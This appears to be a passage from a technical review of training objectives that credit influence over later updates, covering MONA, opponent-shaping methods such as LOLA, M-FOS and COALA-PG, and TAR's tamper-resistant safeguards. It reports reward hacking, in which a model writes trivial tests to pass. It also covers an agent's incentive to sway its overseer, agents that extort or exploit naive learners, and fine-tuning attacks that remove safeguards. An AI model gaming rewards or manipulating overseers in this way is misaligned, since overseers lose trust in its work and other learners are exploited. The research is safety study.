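Even when K limits what training rewards, the effects of the rewarded behaviour can last much longer. Suppose a recommendation lowers accuracy by 1 but drives away users who never return, which raises accuracy by 0.2 at every later step. Over a window of six later steps the total gain is 1.2, so the meta-gradient encourages the recommendation. The users stay away for the rest of training and after deployment, although the meta-gradient did not include those later effects. A short window therefore filters out only influence that takes too long to make up for its initial loss.

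The system's own goals can also cover a longer period than the one it was trained on. Carlsmith gives the example of a model rewarded in training for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It could learn to want as many coins as possible in that time, or as many as possible over all time, and both goals might earn the same reward. Training would not directly pressure the model towards the longer-term goal, but it wouldn't necessarily remove it either. Which goal the model learns would depend on other things, such as which one is simpler to represent. Carlsmith argues that this is possible, but offers no estimate here of how often it happens.

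Influence can also be accidental. In the simulation, recommenders changed the user base even without PBT, because recommending popular articles has that effect whether or not training rewards it. Krueger and colleagues still think hiding the incentive is often better than rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences fixed, since preferences also change for good reasons, such as hearing a convincing argument.

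### Recent tests of how far credit reaches

Two recent studies of language model agents vary how far ahead reward is credited within a task, rather than across weight updates. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) compares trained agents, which gather evidence over several steps before answering a question, with several standard planning methods. Agents rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like a planner that considers all the remaining steps, while those rewarded for the immediate progress of each step behaved most like one that looks only one step ahead.

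The study then varied the discount factor, which sets how much later progress counts towards the current action. The behaviour switched from one type to the other between 0.50 and 0.70. The cost-and-return example has a similar threshold, where the sign of the credit flips at a discount factor of about 0.91. Agents rewarded at every step still planned ahead when that reward ranked strategies in the same order as the final outcome, so step-by-step feedback did not by itself make them short-sighted.

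*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) deliberately extends the horizon across episodes. An agent attempts the same task several times, starting from the same situation, and writes a reflection after each attempt to guide the next one. The return for an action in episode n is the reward from the rest of that episode plus a share of the reward from each later one:

Gₙ = gₙ + Σ γᵐ⁻ⁿ · gₘ, with the sum running over the later episodes m

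The discount factor γ applies between episodes. If γ is 0, exploring in the first episode is worthwhile only if it increases reward in that episode. If exploring lowers reward by 0.5 in one episode and raises it by 1 in the next, it is worthwhile when γ exceeds 0.5. The agent carries its reflections from one episode to the next, and without some carried state, its early exploration could not affect later episodes.

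Here the incentive that Krueger and colleagues want to hide serves a good purpose, because the agent accepts a lower reward now to improve its later performance. The reward formula makes the incentive explicit, so the developer can turn it off by setting γ to 0. With PBT in the prisoner's dilemma, the discount factor was already 0.

### A short horizon as a safety setting

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training agents with a deliberately short horizon. Their concern is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that the developer would not want and may be unable to recognize. An agent trained with their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, maximizes

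rᴵ + rᴬ

at each step and ignores all later rewards. The term rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. It earned high rewards in training, but its code did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. Across ten random seeds, the model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its code did much better on the separate tests.

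Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent does. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's current judgement, for example by making an action look better than it is. MONA also does not prevent bad actions that earn a high reward in a single step.

The approval has to be a prediction. If the overseer bases it on the observed outcome, later rewards get back into the objective, and Farquhar and colleagues find that multi-step hacking can return. In the cost-and-return example, the act's credit is −1 if the overseer doesn't foresee the benefit and so gives no approval, but +1 if the overseer scores the act after seeing the returns, whether or not anyone understands how the act produced them.

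Selection could reintroduce the incentive in the same way. The proof covers only the training objective of a single agent, so it would not apply to a developer who trained many MONA agents and kept those that performed best in use. Carlsmith notes that researchers already do something similar when they try several learning algorithms and keep the one that works best, though he considers this pressure weak enough to ignore in his analysis. The proof also does not cover later updates to the weights. MONA defines its horizon in terms of the agent's own actions, and the experiments with language models had only two steps per episode.

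The drawback of a short horizon is that the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, a brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first thought was a mistake. An overseer who relied on expert opinion would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues found that better foresight in the approval improved the agent, and that even noisy foresight could work well. Still, as of January 2025, they did not recommend MONA for current systems, whose risks they considered limited, and presented it as a method to study for AI with strongly superhuman abilities.

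A short interval clearly hurts PBT's performance. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) reports that PBT's greedy selection can lower performance later in training, because good schedules keep the learning rate high for a long time before lowering it. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on simulated robots. They compared 32 agents trained under PBT at an interval of one million steps to 32 agents that had random settings and never copied each other. They also tested their own method, which divides the population into four groups with intervals of 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps and lets the groups exchange agents. The table shows the reward on two of the five tasks.

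| Task | Steps | Random settings | PBT | Four intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 50 million | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 |
| Humanoid | 1 billion | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Walker2D | 50 million | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 |
| Walker2D | 1 billion | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On Walker2D, PBT was ahead early but barely improved after 50 million steps. PBT ended behind the random settings on four of the five tasks. Doulazmi and colleagues attribute this partly to agents with a lower learning rate, which improve quickly at first and so replace agents that would have done better later. PBT could also fall behind when all agents had the same fixed settings, because copying the current leaders made the population too uniform.

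This is compatible with the prisoner's dilemma result, where short intervals made PBT more likely to sacrifice immediate reward, because the benefits arrive at different times. The benefit of cooperating arrives one step later, so it is already part of a learner's score at the next selection. The benefit of a high learning rate may arrive hundreds of millions of steps later, after PBT has replaced the agents that would have received it. A developer who shortened PBT's interval to make a system less far-sighted could therefore lose long-run performance and still reward the system for changing its environment in ways that bring quick benefits.

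## Objectives built to shape a learner's later updates

Krueger and colleagues looked for an unintended incentive. Other researchers deliberately reward a model for its effect on its own or another learner's future updates. They choose how many updates the objective covers, so we can compare that number with how long the influence lasted.

### Generators trained against a future discriminator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two models trained against each other. The generator produces samples, such as images, and the discriminator estimates whether a sample is real or generated. The generator is trained to minimize an objective f(θ_G, θ_D) and the discriminator to maximize it. GANs often have mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. The generator lowers f most by concentrating on whatever the current discriminator rates as most realistic.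 The discriminator then learns to reject those samples, and the generator moves on to others.

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained the generator against the discriminator as it would be K updates later:

f_K(θ_G, θ_D) = f(θ_G, θ_Dᴷ)

Here θ_Dᴷ is the discriminator's weights after K more updates against the current generator. Setting K = 0 gives ordinary GAN training, and a very large K approximates a fully trained discriminator. The generator's gradient passes through all K updates. The procedure then discards those updates, and the real discriminator takes one ordinary step.

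The toy objective f = x·y shows what unrolling adds. The generator controls x and minimizes f, while the discriminator controls y and maximizes it. In ordinary training, (x, y) slowly spirals away from the origin. With K unrolled steps at learning rate η, y becomes y + Kηx, so f_K is xy + Kηx² and the generator's gradient is y + 2Kηx. The extra term pulls x back towards zero. If both learning rates are 0.1, the distance from the origin grows by 0.5% per update at K = 0 and shrinks by 0.5% at K = 1 and by 10% at K = 10. At K = 20 the pull keeps x so small that y shrinks slowly, and the distance eventually shrinks by less than 3% per update.

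The experiments with real GANs also showed large gains, though these did not always rise with K. One test used images of three handwritten digits and counted how many of the 1,000 possible combinations the generator produced. Another used coloured digits and measured how far the generated colours were from those in the data, so lower values are better.

| Unrolled steps (K) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
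| Digit combinations, quarter-size discriminator | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| Digit combinations, half-size discriminator | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |
| Colour mismatch, quarter-size models | 0.073 | 0.142 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Colour mismatch, full-size models | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.025 |

A single unrolled step made the colours worse at every model size, and Metz and colleagues suspect it did so by making training oscillate. They used small models for the digit combinations because reasonably sized ones covered all 1,000 without unrolling. On CIFAR-10, generators trained with different values of K produced images of similar visual quality. But when they searched each generator's outputs for the closest match to each training image, the generator with K = 10 gave the best match for 61% of the images, and the one with K = 0 for less than 1%.

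### Anticipating a response and steering it

The generator's gradient has two parts:

df_K/dθ_G = ∂f/∂θ_G + (∂f/∂θ_Dᴷ) · (dθ_Dᴷ/dθ_G)

The ∂f/∂θ_G term treats the future discriminator as fixed and improves the generator against it. Only the product term rewards the generator for changing what the discriminator will learn, so removing it shows how much of the benefit came from anticipating the discriminator's updates without influencing them.

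Metz and colleagues tried this on a simple dataset of eight clusters arranged in a circle. Training became stable at three unrolled steps with or without the steering term. They suspected that the discriminator was nearly converged at every generator update, which would make the steering term close to zero. They then gave the generator five updates for each discriminator update, so that the discriminator lagged behind. Training now needed five unrolled steps to become stable with the steering term and ten without it.

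The steering term disappears at convergence because the generator and discriminator share one objective, f. Once the discriminator has reached its best response, a small change to its weights no longer changes f, so the generator gains nothing by steering it. The steering term is absent at K = 0 and vanishes again as K becomes very large. This no longer holds when two learners have different objectives, because a small change to an opponent's policy can still help the other player a great deal even after the opponent has reached its own best policy.

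### One update of the opponent

In Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, two agents with separate rewards learn while playing each other. A naive learner treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. Their method, LOLA, has each agent maximize the return it would get after the opponent's next update. The update for agent 1 is

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ∇₁V¹ + δη(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V²

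V¹ and V² are the two agents' expected returns, and the subscripts on ∇ mark whose parameters the derivative is taken with respect to. δ is agent 1's learning rate, and η is the learning rate it assumes for the opponent. A naive learner uses only the δ∇₁V¹ term. In the added term, ∇₂V¹ is how much agent 1 would gain from a change in the opponent's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V² is how agent 1's policy alters the direction of the opponent's learning.

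"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" tests its method, LOLA, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players play repeatedly and each remembers the previous round. Both get −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move, with a probability of 81%, against 21% for the naive learners. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 66% and averaged −1.17.

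A one-update look-ahead was therefore enough to produce behaviour that lasted to the end of training. A LOLA agent also outscored a naive opponent, −1.28 to −1.54. Looking one level deeper, by assuming that the opponent was itself a LOLA agent, did not help. This second-order version scored −1.17 against a LOLA agent, while two ordinary LOLA agents playing each other scored −1.04 each.

LOLA's model of its opponent is wrong whenever the opponent is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", with each agent assuming that it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped itself. This can lead to large losses in the game of chicken, in which each player either swerves or drives straight ahead, and both lose 100 if neither swerves. In later tests reported in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), a LOLA agent typically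 began to drive straight ahead after one update, which teaches most learning opponents to swerve, but two LOLA agents facing each other averaged about −86.

### Why a longer look-ahead can end in extortion

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues varied how many opponent updates a later version of LOLA anticipates. Two of these agents learned to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma when they anticipated few updates, but got low rewards when they anticipated many. A simplified version of the game shows how the number of updates can have this effect.

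Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability y in every round. Player 1 returns each cooperative move with probability r and answers every defection with defection, so r = 1 is tit-for-tat. With the payoffs above, and ignoring the first round, the average rewards per round are

V¹ = −2 + 2y − ry

V² = −2 − y + 2ry

The opponent follows its own gradient, 2r − 1, so it learns to cooperate more if r is above 0.5 and less if it is below. Suppose y starts at 0.5 and the opponent's learning rate is 0.1. Player 1 picks the r that gives it the highest reward after K opponent updates, then keeps r fixed. The table shows that r and the rewards once the opponent has finished learning.

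| Opponent updates anticipated (K) | Best r | Player 1's final reward | Opponent's final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| 100 | 0.525 | −0.525 | −1.95 |

With K = 1, the opponent cannot change enough for player 1 to benefit from being generous. With K = 5, the opponent learns to cooperate fully in time only if player 1 returns every cooperative move. With K = 100, player 1 can make cooperation barely worthwhile, because the opponent has time to learn it anyway. This is extortion, in which the opponent still does best by cooperating but player 1 keeps almost all of the gain.

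In every row, player 1's influence lasts beyond the look-ahead as long as r stays the same. At K = 1 the opponent keeps learning to defect. In the other rows it reaches full cooperation at the last anticipated update, and its own gradient then keeps it there. The learning rate matters as well as the number of updates. A single update at a learning rate of 0.5 moves this opponent as far as five updates at 0.1 and leads to the same choice of r, which is why a one-step method such as LOLA can produce tit-for-tat.

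Extortion works only on an opponent that gives in. If both players return just 52.5% of cooperative moves, cooperation dies out and both end at −2. Meulemans and colleagues found something similar when they froze a policy trained with 20 anticipated updates and trained a new naive learner against it. The frozen policy extorted the naive learner into unfair cooperation, so the low rewards between two such agents came from each trying to extort the other.

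Their explanation is that after a few simulated updates the imagined opponent is still close to the real one, which also resists being shaped, but after many it becomes unrealistically easy to shape. Performance with many simulated updates improved when they added a term for playing against the opponent as it currently is.

### Whole learning runs as episodes

Differentiating through an opponent's updates becomes impractical when there are many of them. According to Lu and colleagues, the method whose three-term policy gradient also accounts for how other agents learn could cover only seven updates in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Their own method, M-FOS, treats a run of 100 opponent updates as one long episode of a larger game, without differentiating through the opponent's learning. Before each update, a separate network, the meta-policy, takes both players' current policies as input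 and outputs the next policy for its own side. Its reward is the sum of the returns over the entire run. Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy with either PPO or a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates the best networks.

They also built M-MAML, which optimizes over the same 100 updates using exact gradients but can choose only its starting policy, after which it follows ordinary gradient steps. The table shows each method's average reward per round against a naive learner.

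| Method | Opponent updates in the objective | Own reward | Naive learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0 | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | 1 | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-MAML | 100 | −1.25 | −1.28 |
| M-FOS | 100 | −0.51 | −2.14 |

M-MAML's horizon was 100 times as long as LOLA's, but it did only slightly better. It had already settled on a strategy close to tit-for-tat and could not change it as the opponent learned. M-FOS, which could change its strategy, played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then alternated between extorting it and defecting. The naive learner changed too slowly to find its best reply before the next switch, so it scored less than the −2 it would have earned from mutual defection. A long horizon was therefore useful only when the outer parameters could exploit it.

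M-FOS also beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but only when it was trained with a genetic algorithm. When it was trained with PPO on the same horizon, the two were about even, with M-FOS at −1.03 and LOLA at −1.02. So how well the outer loop searches can matter as much as the length of the horizon it optimizes over.

Two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate, scoring −1.01 each, if they first trained against naive learners and then gradually switched to playing each other. In the Coin Game, two agents collect coloured coins on a small grid, and each loses points when the other takes its coins. Although these runs covered only 16 updates, M-FOS still shaped an opponent that learned with PPO, scoring 44 points to the opponent's −25. Lu and colleagues suggest that the method could one day shape trading models, recommendation systems and other systems that train on real-world data.

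### Crediting an action for the updates it changes

COALA-PG, the method of Meulemans and colleagues, uses a single policy whose memory covers a whole series of games, so it can observe how the opponent changes between them. Because the opponent's learning becomes part of the environment, an ordinary policy gradient can credit an action for rewards that arrive after the opponent's later updates. The method needs neither the second derivatives that LOLA uses nor access to the opponent's parameters.

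The difficulty is that practical learners update on a batch of games played in parallel. An action in one game of a batch of B contributes only 1/B of the opponent's update, but that update changes the opponent in all B games that follow. COALA-PG gives an action in game b the credit

(1/B) · (rewards in the rest of game b) + (1/B) · (rewards in all later games, summed over the batch)

Suppose B is 100, and an action lowers the reward in its own game by 1 but changes the opponent so that the reward in each of the 100 later games rises by 0.03. The total gain of 3 exceeds the loss, so the action is worth taking, and the formula gives it a credit of −0.01 + 0.03 = +0.02. As Meulemans and colleagues describe it, the M-FOS rule leaves out the 1/B on the current game, so the credit becomes −1 + 0.03 = −0.97 and the agent learns to avoid the action. The objective still includes the later updates,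 but the rule gives them so little relative weight that the agent behaves as if they were not included.

COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, while the M-FOS rule, used with the same recurrent network, led the whole group to defect. Ignoring the batch altogether also led to defection. M-FOS had succeeded in this game earlier, but with tiny policies and exactly computed returns.

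In this setting, learning-aware agents that trained only with each other never escaped mutual defection, because no partner updated its policy within the series, so they could not observe how their actions affected a learner. Mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents did cooperate, and the presence of naive learners made it possible for the learning-aware agents to cooperate with each other.

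COALA-PG's behaviour also depended on when its horizon ended. Over a series of games against a naive learner, an agent first taught the learner to cooperate, then exploited it towards the end, when little future reward was left to protect. In a game where apples grow only if someone cleans a river and players can temporarily freeze each other, a similar agent got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and to freeze it less often. The naive learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with the other methods.

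### Resistance to later fine-tuning

The objectives so far reward influence on someone else's learning. An outer loop can also choose a model's weights based on how they respond to that model's own later training. Developers of open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download, have a reason to do this because a small amount of further training, called fine-tuning, can remove the safeguards. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) proposes training a model so that it is hard to adapt to a harmful use, even for someone who has the weights. The developer must know the harmful use in advance and have data that approximate it.

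Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied this idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. Each of the 750 outer steps then works as follows:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copies for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how well the safeguard has survived in the fine-tuned copies.
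3. Update the original weights to improve that result, with a further loss term that protects the model's general abilities.

The outer loss covers 64 later updates, but the gradient does not pass through any of them because backpropagating through them would take far too much memory at this size. Instead, TAR takes the gradient at the fine-tuned weights and applies it directly to the original weights. In meta-gradient notation, this replaces every Jacobian product J(t→N) with the identity matrix, as if a small change to the starting weights survived fine-tuning unchanged.

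The choice of outer loss determined how much of the 64-step run the safeguard covered. Earlier work on self-destructing models made the attacker's own training loss as high as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this raised the loss sharply for the first few fine-tuning steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. When they instead rewarded the model for staying maximally uncertain about the restricted material, the attacker eventually made little progress at any point in the 64 steps. The simulated run was the same length in both cases, so the resistance could end well before the last simulated step.

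They tested the finished models against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long, about eight times the simulated length. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. The table shows the average accuracy over all the attacks for TAR and for RMU, an existing method for removing knowledge from a model.

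| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before and after attack | TAR, before and after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% |

In biosecurity, the attacks restored about 86% of the accuracy that RMU had removed and about 17% of what TAR had removed. TAR also lowered accuracy on questions about other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The largest drop, from 67.3% to 54.7%, came when TAR targeted biosecurity.

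TAR worked much less well for refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary model. This version also used 64 simulated steps, but only 100 outer steps and a different loss. The TAR model's score on a test of conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

The team that built TAR ran these tests itself, and it had added some of the attacks to the test set after they broke earlier versions. A re-test by outsiders would therefore probably show weaker resistance. The averages also hide the most successful attack, which matters most because a real attacker can try several approaches and keep the one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues report weaker resistance to some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those they had simulated. They expect that adding such cases to training would close the gaps, and they patched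 some of them, but a developer cannot list every kind in advance.

### How the simulated length compares with the lasting effect

The table sets the number of later updates in each objective beside the length of the test.

| Method | Later updates in the objective | Length of the test | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled GANs | Up to 20 | Runs of 100,000 steps or more | More varied samples, steadier training |
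| LOLA | 1 | A full training run | Mostly tit-for-tat |
| M-FOS | 100, or 16 in the Coin Game | The same number | Exploits naive learners |
| COALA-PG | A whole series of games | The same series | Shapes naive learners, then exploits them near the end |
| TAR | 64 | Mostly 500 | Knowledge mostly stays restricted, refusals mostly fail |

The GAN and LOLA methods repeat their short look-ahead at every update, so their results don't measure how long the effect of a single look-ahead lasts. The GAN generator faces a new K-step objective tens of thousands of times, and each one corrects it in a similar way. Measuring that would require stopping the outer loop and letting the other learner continue, as Meulemans and colleagues did with their frozen extortion policy. M-FOS and COALA-PG do stop the outer loop, but their tests run no longer than the horizon their objectives cover.

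TAR is the only one of the five whose developers froze the result and then trained well past the simulated length. It still resisted regaining knowledge after 64 steps, probably because an attacker who makes no progress in 64 steps starts the 65th from almost the same position as the first. A safeguard that only delays the attacker for a few steps doesn't have this effect, which fits the failure of the loss that penalized only the start of the run.

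The knowledge and refusal experiments both simulated 64 steps but had very different results, so the number of simulated steps alone cannot predict how long resistance lasts. Tamirisa and colleagues did not report how resistance changes with that number. Their main comparisons held it fixed and varied the loss, the kind of safeguard and the kind of attack, each of which made a clear difference.
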